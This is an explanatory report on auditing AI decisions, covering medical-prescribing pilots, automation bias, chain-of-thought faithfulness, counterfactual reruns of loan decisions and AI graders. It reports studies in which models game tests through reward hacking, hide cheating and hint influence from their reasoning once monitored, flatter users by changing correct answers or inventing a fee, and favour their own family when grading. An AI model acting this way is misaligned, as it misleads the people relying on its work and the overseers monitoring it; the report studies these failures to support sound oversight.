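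The right *n* may also be much smaller than the number of patients. Utah requires that a system like Nolla's miss no hard stops across hundreds of cases, but only patients who have a hard stop count toward that test. If 300 people use the system and ten of them are pregnant or otherwise ineligible, *n* is ten. Catching all ten is compatible with a system that misses up to 26% of hard stops. (The 3/*n* shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small samples.) A company could learn more by running the system on several hundred invented patients who all have hard stops. Utah has outside auditors stress-test the pilots' guardrails, and they could include tests like this.

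Sampling makes rare errors even harder to find. Suppose a system issues 2,000 prescriptions in a month, ten of them dangerous, and physicians review a random 10%. There is about a 35% chance that the sample misses all ten. Utah therefore requires a full review of any reported adverse event in pilots like Nolla's, but reporting depends on a patient or doctor noticing the harm and connecting it to the prescription.

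A clean record also applies only to the version of the system that was reviewed. Doctronic's plan includes regular updates to its clinical guidelines and "feedback loops" that use patients' outcomes in training. An update may well improve the system, but it can also introduce an error that the old version never made. The count of clean cases therefore has to restart after each update, unless the company can show that the relevant behaviour did not change.

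These calculations all assume that physicians recognise every error they see. If they catch only a fraction *s* of those errors, the upper limit rises to about 3/(*sn*).

| Cases reviewed, no errors found | Reviewers catch every error | Reviewers catch half | Reviewers catch one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 1.5% |

### Doctors who defer to the machine

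Reviewers may catch fewer errors when they see the machine's answer before forming their own, a tendency psychologists call *automation bias*. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases, along with advice from ChatGPT that the doctors were free to ignore. One group received correct advice throughout, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically.

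Experience gives doctors some protection against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans beside a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but when it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

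Neither experiment involved refills or acne, and a physician who only has to check a prescription may be more alert than one trying to make a diagnosis. But if Utah's reviewers caught errors at the rate of the least experienced radiologists, 500 reviews that found no errors would support an upper limit on the error rate of about 3% instead of 0.6%.

A second physician adds little if the same confident recommendation misleads both. Utah could reduce the problem by having physicians record their own decision before they see the system's, though this would take longer. To estimate *s*, it could also slip prescriptions with known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch.

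Reviewers may also have a reason to be lenient. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, is one of the physicians overseeing its pilot, and Doctronic's monthly reports to the state include observations from its in-house physicians. Hospital peer review would normally exclude anyone with a financial interest in the verdict, though these doctors know the system well and may be honest. Utah partly addresses the problem by having outside auditors and academic organisations examine decision logs with patients' identities removed, and by verifying the companies' key figures itself.

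### Scoring a model's clinical reasoning

Some researchers have asked physicians to score an AI model's written reasoning. Several have used the *R-IDEA* scale, which medical teachers developed to grade trainees' notes. It awards up to ten points: four for a summary that picks out the important facts, and two each for a ranked list of possible diagnoses, an explanation of the leading one, and an explanation of the alternatives. The Utah pilots have no comparable scale.

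In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview 20 teaching cases, each in four stages, from the patient's first complaint to the test results. The model wrote up its reasoning at every stage, and two physicians scored it on the R-IDEA scale. Of the 80 write-ups, 78 earned full marks. The physicians' scores had a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed far more closely than doctors usually do when reviewing hospital care, probably because a scorer can see whether a note explains an alternative diagnosis without deciding whether the explanation is right.

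The study compared these scores with results from an earlier experiment on the same cases, *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (Cabral, Restrepo and colleagues, 2024). Cabral and colleagues also counted the write-ups with incorrect reasoning.

| Author of the write-up | Median R-IDEA score | Full marks | Incorrect reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
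| GPT-4 | 10 | 47 of 80 | 13.8% |
| Senior physicians | 9 | 28 of 80 | 12.5% |
| Physicians in training | 8 | 16 of 72 | 2.8% |

The physicians in training had the lowest scores and the fewest errors, possibly because they wrote less. A longer explanation earns more points but also creates more chances for error. The numbers are small, with two faulty write-ups from the trainees and eleven from GPT-4. Still, a hospital choosing among these writers on R-IDEA scores alone would have preferred the one with the highest rate of incorrect reasoning. The scale can also hardly distinguish o1-preview from a better model, because o1-preview scored almost full marks.

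Blinding is difficult in such studies because a scorer may recognise a model's thorough, evenly organised prose. In another part of their study, Brodeur and colleagues had physicians grade diagnoses of real emergency patients without telling them whether another physician or a model had made each one. The graders mostly could not tell, but a short list of diagnoses gives far fewer clues to its author than a page of reasoning.

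In *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for faults in the reasoning behind correct answers. They gave a version of GPT-4 that can read images 207 picture quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and had it describe the image, recall the relevant medical knowledge and reason towards an answer. It answered 81.6% of the quizzes correctly, compared with 77.8% for physicians working without reference material. But when its answer was correct, physicians still found a flaw in its explanation 35.5% of the time, most often in its description of the image.

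These models are old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. But the mistake Jin and colleagues found could still matter for a system like Nolla's, which also works from photographs and chooses among a few options. If such a system mistook a rash for acne scars but still selected a suitable cream, a physician who checked only the prescription would record agreement.

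## Whether an AI's stated reasons produced its decision

Physicians who score a model's explanation can tell whether the argument is sound, but a sound argument may have played no part in producing the model's answer. This matters to people who act on the explanation. If a lender's AI agent refuses an applicant and tells her that her debts are too high, she may spend a year paying them off before she applies again. If it actually refused her because of her address, it will probably refuse her again.

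An AI's stated reasons are faithful if they match what produced its decision, though some papers use the word differently. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls a reasoning step unfaithful when the evidence available to the agent does not support it. A reviewer can find that kind of fault by reading the decision record, but finding out whether an argument caused a decision usually takes an experiment.

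### Why written reasoning leaves things out

Most current models write working notes, often called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A language model produces text a word or part of a word at a time and computes each piece from everything already written, so the notes can affect the answer. For example, once a model has written that an applicant earns $3,000 a month, it can use that figure in the next step. But each piece of text also depends on billions of calculations that aren't written down, so an applicant's address can make a refusal more likely without appearing in the notes.

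Ordinary training does little to make a model's stated reasons match the ones that produced its decision. Developers mostly reward a model for getting the right answer or finishing the task, so written reasoning that helps it do so earns the same reward whether or not it mentions everything that influenced the decision. Models have also learned from human writing what a respectable justification looks like.

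A model's notes are most informative when a problem is too hard to solve without them, as multiplying two six-digit numbers is for most people. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) that even necessary notes may omit some of what influenced the answer. Models are also getting better at reasoning without notes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that this ability improves as models get better at predicting text, and that some design changes also improve it. Reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model's successful attempts, can also give models more control over what they write in their notes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor through its notes, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

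The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

### Planting a hint

Researchers most often test faithfulness by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the model's notes mention the hint. If the hint changes 40 answers out of 100, and the notes mention it in 10 of those 40 cases, the faithfulness rate is 10/40, or 25%.

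The approach dates from 2023. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues showed models worked examples in which the correct answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the models' written reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. These edits changed the answers on some tasks but mostly left them the same on others. Both studies used models that developers had not yet trained to reason at length.

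Two later studies tested models with that training. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested two models, and Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models. The table shows Young's lowest and highest results.

| Model | Tested by | Notes mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 25% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Anthropic | 39% |
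| Seed-1.6-Flash | Young | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | Young | 89.9% |

None of these models is among the strongest today, so the percentages are a poor guide to a current agent, but the differences between results are more informative. A model's family and training predicted its faithfulness better than its size did, so an organisation can't assume that a result for one model applies to another. The kind of hint also mattered. Across the models Young tested, the notes mentioned hints that appealed to consistency 35.5% of the time and hints that invited the model to agree with the user 53.9% of the time. In Anthropic's experiments, notes that left out the hint tended to be longer than notes that mentioned it, so a longer note isn't evidence that the model disclosed the hint.

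By a rough keyword count, the models Young tested acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their working notes but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it. A simpler possibility is that short answers leave out most of what was in the notes. Either way, an auditor who sees only the letter to the applicant may miss an admission in the decision record.

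These rates depend partly on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three automatic methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. On hints that invited agreement with the user, two of the methods agreed with each other barely more often than chance.

Researchers also disagree about whether notes that leave out the hint are unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that they can be faithful. For example, a person who hears an expert's opinion may reconsider the question, find a real argument for the expert's answer and write down only that argument. The account is incomplete, but it may accurately describe the last steps. An auditor would still want to know about the expert's opinion, because without it the person would have answered differently.

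### One changed fact in a loan file

An auditor of loan decisions would change a fact that normally appears in a loan file. Suppose a credit union's agent refuses a car loan because the instalments would take too much of the applicant's income, but the applicant suspects that her address counted against her. To test this, the auditor copies the file, changes only the postal district, and runs each version 30 times.

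| | Her district | Another district |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 9 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Refused | 21 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Refusals whose reasons mention the district | 1 of 21 | 0 of 6 |

Her income is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the 50-percentage-point difference. Chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand such tests. The district affected the decision, but the stated reasons almost never mentioned it.

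Each version of a file has to be run repeatedly because a model can give different answers to the same file. If an agent approves a particular file 70% of the time, two runs of that unchanged file will disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). An auditor who ran each version once could easily mistake this random variation for discrimination.

Arcuschin and colleagues ran tests like this on loan, hiring and university admission decisions by seven models. A language model read 30 files from each task and proposed facts that might influence the decision. The researchers then created pairs of files that differed in one of those facts, and kept the facts that changed decisions in a consistent direction but that the models rarely gave as a reason.

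The two loan applications in one pair differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing its debt-to-income ratio. It approved the other, which had the same ratio, with the stated reason that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the debt.

That pair could be a fluke, because the model processed each version only once. Stronger evidence comes from 2,500 applications, where the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision flipped, its stated reasons included religion only 12.4% of the time.

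To separate influence from chance, Arcuschin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs where the decision flips. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model approves only the first version, and *c* the number in which it approves only the second. If the changed fact has no influence, the two counts should be about equal. The test measures how far apart they are:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

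If 1,000 pairs produce 60 flips in one direction and 30 in the other, the result is 900/90, or 10. A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Arcuschin and colleagues used a stricter threshold because they tested many facts at once.

In the hiring task, several models slightly favoured women and applicants whose names suggested they were Black, typically by 3 to 5 points. One model favoured applicants who spoke Spanish. For about a third of the effects across all three tasks, the 95% interval included zero, so some of these effects may be smaller than reported or absent. The method also can't show whether an influence is unfair. Speaking Spanish, for example, may be useful in some jobs.

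An applicant who lost a loan to an effect this small would have no realistic way to prove it from her own file. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3.7 percentage points around an approval rate of 50%, an auditor would have to run each version nearly 3,000 times.

### Punishing bad reasoning can hide it

A developer who finds admissions of cheating in a model's notes may be tempted to train the model to stop making them. OpenAI tried this in *CoT Monitoring* (2025). It also used GPT-4o to monitor other models doing programming tasks for *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task. One shortcut was to quit the tests early so that they appeared to pass. GPT-4o caught reward hacking 60% of the time when it saw only the models' actions and 95% of the time when it also read their notes, even though the notes were imperfect.

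OpenAI then penalised a model in training when the monitor flagged its notes. A little of this training improved the model's behaviour. With more, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its notes.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google later did something similar by accident, when a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The training run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The table restates the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), with the first two measures set to 100 at the start.

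| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | 100 | 126 |
| Words about shortcuts in its reasoning | 100 | 39 |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | 11.2% | 36.4% |

The solutions showed more signs of shortcuts than before, even though mentions of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%. Someone who read only the reasoning might have credited the developers with an improvement. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46.

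In a comparable run where the model's reasoning was hidden from the grading process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at a roughly constant rate. This suggests that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, though one comparison between small runs can't show how strong the effect would be in a leading model. Even with the penalty, the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end of the run, so reading its reasoning remained worthwhile.

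A developer that trains an agent to score well on its reasoning could get the same result. It would be better to fix whatever rewards bad decisions, such as a test that faulty code can pass. If the developer trains on reviewers' verdicts anyway, it should check whether the agent's decisions improved along with its written reasoning.

Avoiding such penalties does not guarantee honest notes. Young recounts that when Anthropic's researchers trained models in settings where hints allowed them to cheat, the notes mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes a different penalty, which discouraged a model from straying too far from its original behaviour during training. Under that penalty, the model learned to cheat while its notes described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

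### People misreport their reasons too

Human explanations have some of the same faults. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

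People will even defend a choice they didn't make. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they used a conjuring trick to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap in at most about a quarter of these trials. Some who missed it praised details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call this failure to notice *choice blindness*.

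Some human reports are more reliable. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people describe their thinking much better when they talk while working on a problem than when asked afterwards why they did something. An auditor has a similar reason to prefer an agent's working notes to an explanation it generates a week later, though the hint experiments show that the notes can leave out important influences.

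Courts, hospitals and intelligence agencies review human reasoning even though people don't always explain their decisions fully. They can do this because much of the review doesn't depend on an accurate account of what produced the decision. The CIA's reviewers compared a confidence level with the sources behind it, and a doctor who reads that nobody recorded an X-ray can look for the result in the notes. It would be unreasonable to reject an AI agent merely because its explanations are sometimes incomplete, when the official it replaces has the same weakness.

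The comparison has limits. A loan officer's hidden preference affects only that officer's cases, and colleagues with different preferences may offset it, but when a credit union uses one model for every application, the model's preference can affect thousands of decisions. Developers can also change how a model explains itself without changing how it decides, as Google's training run shows. On the other hand, an auditor can give a model the same file 30 times without the model retaining any memory of earlier runs, which is impossible with a loan officer.

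### Judging the explanation on offer

Some researchers think faithfulness matters less for accountability than these experiments suggest. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) describes accountability as a relationship in which someone explains their conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can ask questions and pass judgment. The forum judges the explanation it receives, because it can't observe the person's thoughts. The paper proposes treating an AI system's rationale the same way, even if the system produced it after the decision, but does not claim that the system is morally responsible.

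In their experiment, they trained one version of each of three small models on everyday social rules about fairness and cheating, and a second version on rules rewritten to break those norms. They then tested the models on 100 dilemmas. In one type, a personal assistant discovers that its user is hiding a secret, such as an addiction, from a partner, and must either reveal it or keep quiet. The models trained on the rewritten rules justified their choices by self-interest more often. An auditor who noticed this change in a model's rationales would have a reason to examine its training data.

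But instructions given to the models at the time could suppress or bring out this pattern. An auditor who attributes a rationale to the training data therefore also needs to know what instructions the model received.

Nguyen and colleagues are right that a forum can make good use of an unfaithful explanation, as appeal judges already do. If the stated reasons wouldn't justify the decision, it fails on the organisation's own account, and the forum doesn't need to know what caused it.

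A good explanation shows that someone could defend the decision, but not that the agent would have decided the same way about a similar applicant from another district. A language model can easily produce a respectable explanation for either answer. This is part of why it matters that US courts reject reasons an agency supplies only after someone has sued.

### Checking claims against the logs

An agent's account usually includes claims about what it did, which are easier to check than claims about why it did it. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, an AI companion they had built, which chatted with nine of their colleagues for about a month. Lita kept facts about each user, observations about their habits, and a diary of how it had supposedly changed. It also described itself as growing through its conversations.

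Ikeda and Ishikawa worked out which part of the software would have to run for each claim to be true, then looked for evidence in the source code and logs. They classified each claim as supported, contradicted or unresolved, and compared the results with what users believed.

| What Lita was supposed to do | Users' view | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Remember earlier conversations | above the middle of the scale | this part of the memory worked |
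| Understand each user's interests | at the middle of the scale | the software had discarded 73.6% of its observations and never strengthened one |
| Change and grow through conversations | one of nine agreed | the step that should have built up changes never ran |

This happened because the software checked whether two observations were similar by splitting them into words at the spaces, but Lita's notes were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. Users had no way to see the problem, because they could tell whether Lita remembered yesterday's conversation but not what it had discarded.

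Nine colleagues are too few to show how often users believe such claims, but the method doesn't depend on their number. An auditor of the loan agent could ask, for each sentence of its explanation, what record would exist if the sentence were true. If the agent claims to have reviewed three months of bank statements, the log should show three files opened before the decision. If the agent opened only one, the claim is false, and the unopened statements can't have influenced the decision unless their contents reached the agent another way.

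An auditor can't use the same log to settle a claim such as "the decision rested mainly on income". The log can show that the agent read the income figure, but it will also show that the agent read the address, usually in the same document. Ikeda and Ishikawa treat "unresolved" as a proper finding, and an auditor should use it here instead of giving the agent the benefit of the doubt.

### Rerunning the decision

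To settle such a claim, the auditor has to run the decision again with something changed. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system that does this automatically. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code, giving the range of a function's output as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although the code didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

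For each puzzling behaviour, an AI investigator proposes causes and tests them with 5 to 15 edits of this kind. A complete investigation costs about $1 to $2, far less than the £11,000 that a British hospital pays for an outside review of one case. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effect of each edit and do not treat the investigator's explanations as the truth, because many are probably incomplete.

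They also tested whether tools that read a model's internal activity could replace these reruns. They gave another AI model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools often detected both the relevant fact and the behaviour, but almost never showed that one caused the other. Similar tools had helped in earlier experiments on models trained to have a hidden quirk, so such tools may be better at finding implanted behaviour than at explaining ordinary decisions.

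Reruns can also test the reasons an agent does give. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent with themselves, describes a test that changes whatever the model called decisive. If the loan agent says it refused an applicant because of her debts, the auditor removes the debts from the file and reruns the decision. If the agent still refuses and now cites her short employment history, the debts were not decisive.

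If changing an applicant's debts doesn't change the decision, the debts may still have influenced it, because two causes can each be enough. Suppose the agent refuses anyone with large debts and also anyone from a certain district. It will still refuse an applicant who meets both conditions if the auditor changes only her address or only her debts. Each test suggests that the changed fact didn't matter, and the auditor can find the pattern only by changing both together. With ten facts, there are 45 pairs to test.

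Edits can also change more than the auditor intended. Arcuschin and colleagues' software sometimes produced unlikely people, such as a Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, and a model might react to the odd combination instead of the religion. If an agent uses a tool to look up a credit report during the rerun, and the report has changed since the original decision, the auditor can't tell whether the edit or the new report changed the outcome. The organisation has to keep the original tool replies and use them in the rerun, and it needs access to the same version of the model.

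Even a perfect rerun shows only how the agent tends to decide, so some doubt remains about what happened in one particular run. In the loan example, the agent refused the applicant's file 70% of the time with her real district and 20% of the time with another. At most 20 of every 70 refusals would therefore have happened anyway. If those rates are accurate, there is at least a 71% chance (50/70) that she would have got the loan with the other district.

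## AI systems as reviewers of reasoning

Rerunning an AI agent can show what influenced its decision, but someone first has to choose which decisions to rerun. A credit union that makes 10,000 loan decisions a year would need 5,000 hours to review each one for half an hour, which is nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Half an hour is realistic. Okada, Oba and Yanai report in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026) that managers at Panasonic spend longer than that on feedback for an average security report. Their AI grader scored a typical report on ten criteria in just over three minutes, for about four cents. At that price, grading all 10,000 loan decisions would cost about $420.

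An organisation sets up an AI grader by giving a language model the decision record and written criteria, such as "the income figure excludes one-time payments". The grader scores each criterion and should cite the passage behind each score, so that a person can check it without rereading the whole file. For the car loan, a useful grader would point to the $2,700 insurance payout in the bank statements. Before relying on the scores, the organisation has experts independently grade a sample of the same files and measures how closely the grader's scores match theirs.

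### Judging an argument without the answer

For most real decisions, nobody can give the grader a correct answer to compare with. Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, test an auditor that works without one. The auditor is a language model that scores another model's written reasoning from 0 to 1 on four criteria:

- **logic:** the conclusion follows from the steps;
- **evidence:** every claim rests on the evidence supplied;
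- **alternatives:** the reasoning deals with competing explanations;
- **causation:** the evidence suits the causal question, since a correlation alone can't show what would happen if somebody intervened.

The auditor combines the four scores and passes reasoning that reaches 0.8. It returns anything lower to the model with a critique, for up to five rounds. If the reasoning still falls short, the system declines to answer and specifies what evidence is missing.

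Chang and Geng first tried this on 500 school maths problems, each with a confident but wrong hint from the user. In one problem, Llama 3.3 70B calculated 20 + 25 = 45 but answered 50 "to align with your suggestion". The auditor pointed out the contradiction, and Llama changed its answer to 45. The auditor didn't need to know the right answer to spot this fault. The table shows accuracy for four of the six models.

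| Model | No hint | Wrong hint | Wrong hint, after a strict audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.4% | 83.6% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.2% | 90.2% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 97.2% | 91.6% | 94.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.4% | 95.4% | 98.0% |

The real gains may be much smaller. Across all six models, the reported accuracies imply about 124 more correct answers after the strict audit than before it. But an appendix to the same paper reports that the audit changed only 46 answers from wrong to right and changed 32 from right to wrong, a net gain of 14.

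A polite auditor did more harm and turned 88 correct answers into wrong ones. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly calculated that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The polite auditor praised the calculation but asked whether the user's hint of $11,403 meant that Claude had missed a setup fee. Claude then invented a fee to reach $11,403.

The audit was less useful on 1,000 short cases about cause and effect. Each contained a trap, such as a seasonal change in workload that could explain an improvement credited to a new policy. The auditor detected 77% to 91% of errors, depending on the model, but the models left about half of the detected errors uncorrected. They also abandoned 21% to 32% of their correct answers when criticized. The strictest audit changed accuracy by between −2.2 and +9.7 percentage points. Some of the auditor's critiques were wrong. For instance,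 its diagnoses of selection bias were right only a third of the time.

The choice of grader could reverse the verdict on whether criticism helped. Chang and Geng had GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 grade the same answers from five models, before and after criticism. Criticism improved the answers of four models on balance by GPT-4o's grades, but of only one by GPT-5.2's.

In 51 of the causal cases, no version of the audit corrected any of the five models. Eight of these cases had no reasoning to examine, usually just the verdict "VALID". In many others, the argument was orderly but rested on a mistaken idea, such as treating past trends as proof that an intervention would work. The loan agent's error was similar. Its arithmetic was correct, so a grader that reads only the agent's notes will find nothing wrong. The grader also needs the bank statements and a criterion that requires it to check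 what each deposit was.

### A checklist from security analysts

People who do the work can suggest criteria for reviewing it. To develop criteria for analysts' reports on whether cyberattack alerts are genuine, Okada and colleagues studied 13 published guidelines and interviewed 15 practitioners from eight organisations. One practitioner complained that reports often just list network addresses, leaving the reader to find out what the systems at those addresses are for. Others wanted to see how the analyst had ruled out a false alarm. Items on the resulting checklist include, for example, whether the report compares the suspicious behaviour with normal traffic and whether it gives evidence for each observation.

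The grader assesses each report in two ways. One asks the model the checklist questions directly. The other first turns each question into specific points to look for in that report. For example, if an analyst blames odd traffic on maintenance, the grader checks whether the report describes the work, whether the times match and whether other devices behaved the same way. The grader combines both assessments into a score from 1 to 5.

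Okada and colleagues compared these scores with practitioners' average ratings on 755 checklist items from 40 real reports and 10 written by a language model. Rank correlations were between 0.38 and 0.66 across six models. The table shows four of the models, with their typical error in points on the five-point scale.

| Model | Correlation: direct questions only | Correlation: full method | Typical error: direct questions only | Typical error: full method |
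|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.65 | 0.66 | 1.24 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 1.27 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 0.60 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 1.52 | 1.06 |

With the two GPT-4.1 models, the more elaborate method barely improved the ranking but brought the scores much closer to the practitioners'. Direct questions had produced generous scores for almost everything. Neither a correlation nor the consistency version of the ICC reveals that kind of leniency, so an organisation with a pass mark should also check the size of the errors.

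The second test used 44 good reports that the researchers had deliberately damaged, for instance by deleting the reasons for a conclusion. The full method clearly identified the damage in 29 reports, partly identified it in 9 and missed it in 6. With direct questions alone, the figures were 16, 15 and 13. This test measured misses but not false alarms, and one practitioner found that the full method overstated minor issues. All 40 real reports concluded that the alert was harmless, so the study also provides little evidence of how well the grader would judge a report on a successful attack.

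### Scoring each stage of a decision

A single score for a long piece of work can hide where the errors occurred. Du, Ahlawat and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Assessing AI Agent Decisions and Outcomes in AutoML Pipelines*, propose scoring every stage separately from the final result. They studied agents that build predictive models by preparing data, choosing what information to use and selecting a type of model. None of the 23 systems they surveyed scored these decisions independently of the finished model's performance.

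A bad decision by an AI agent can improve a model's test results. For example, if the agent lets information from the test data leak into the training data, the finished model scores better in testing than it will in use. Du and colleagues' evaluator reads the agent's logs and scores each decision from 0 to 100, based on how appropriate, complete, efficient and risky it is and whether it fits earlier decisions.

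In the main test, the evaluator examined 125 decisions, 75 of them with planted faults. It caught 68 faults and raised 5 false alarms among the 50 sound decisions. The paper attributes the scores to a language model in one place and to fixed rules in another, so the result is weak evidence for AI grading in particular.

Faults would also be much rarer in ordinary use than in the test. Suppose 2% of 10,000 decisions are faulty and the evaluator performs equally well. It would catch about 181 of the 200 faulty decisions but also flag 980 sound ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. As with low-scoring forecasts, a flag is a reason to review a decision but not to reverse it automatically.

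In another test of letting a grader see the logs, Du and colleagues wrote 60 short pieces of reasoning, 12 of them valid and the rest with faults such as invented facts or contradictions. An evaluator that checked claims against logs and other files classified 75% correctly, compared with 27% for a language model that judged the reasoning without this procedure. The evaluator did worst when an agent's reasoning did not match its action, recognising only half of those cases.

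The researchers also reran parts of the process with 45 alternative choices. Final performance changed by −4.9% to +8.3%, and by only 1.6% on average, so a questionable choice often has little effect on the result. *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that nine agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools, differed much more in planning and tool use than in how often they reached the right answer.

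### Labels that are correct and misleading

Many evaluations use simple automated detectors, which search an agent's log for a pattern and attach a label such as "verified". *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka, October 2026) audited such labels by giving agents a calculator that sometimes returned wrong results. Each of eight models attempted the same 500 arithmetic problems twice.

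In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 in its next step without commenting or repeating the calculation. The detector recorded no verification because its rule counts a check only when the agent sends the same calculation to the tool again. The label was correct under that rule, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent had trusted its calculator. Conversely, when an agent got stuck in a loop and kept repeating a calculation, the detector recorded this as verification.

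Silent corrections like Claude's accounted for 10% to 85% of the cases in which the detectors could trace a fault's effect, depending on the model. A human reviewer agreed with the verification label in 67 of 81 runs, or 83%. But most runs contained no verification, so chance alone would produce high agreement, and kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.29. Two people who labelled a random sample without seeing the detector's verdict agreed with each other no better. Even people find it hard to judge whether an agent checked, so a more sophisticated grader might not solve the problem until someone defines checking more clearly.

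A label based on a model's behavior in one task may also be a poor guide to its behavior in another. Three models redid between 41% and 70% of the faulty arithmetic calculations, but none in a chemistry task where they could not easily work out the numbers themselves. When a database returned a wrong value, agents used it in 681 of 702 traceable cases.

Technical failures can also distort scores. One model appeared to get 52% of chemistry questions right with working tools, but scored 97% once the researchers excluded runs in which the server had mishandled its requests. Adeniji and colleagues recommend publishing four things with each label: the evidence for it, whether the detector's question applied to the run, whether something cut the run short, and any human correction.

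### What sways a grader

Language models that grade reasoning show biases unrelated to its quality. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured favouritism among the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families of open-weight models. Models from each family compared pairs of answers, but no model graded its own.

Awuni and colleagues tested whether graders score answers from their own model family more favourably by keeping the answers fixed and changing the grader. They needed this method to separate bias from answer quality, because Qwen's grader rated Qwen's answers higher by a wide margin, but the other graders also rated them highly because they were good. In all four families, the grader gave its own family's answers more support than the other graders did, by between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. Gemma's answers, for example, received 54.3% of the available support from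 Gemma's grader and an average of 45.9% from the other three.

Graders found text from their own model family easier to predict, which may partly explain why they favour it. This bias matters to an organisation that uses one developer's model both to make decisions and to grade them. The organisation can use a grader from another family, but that grader will have its own quirks.

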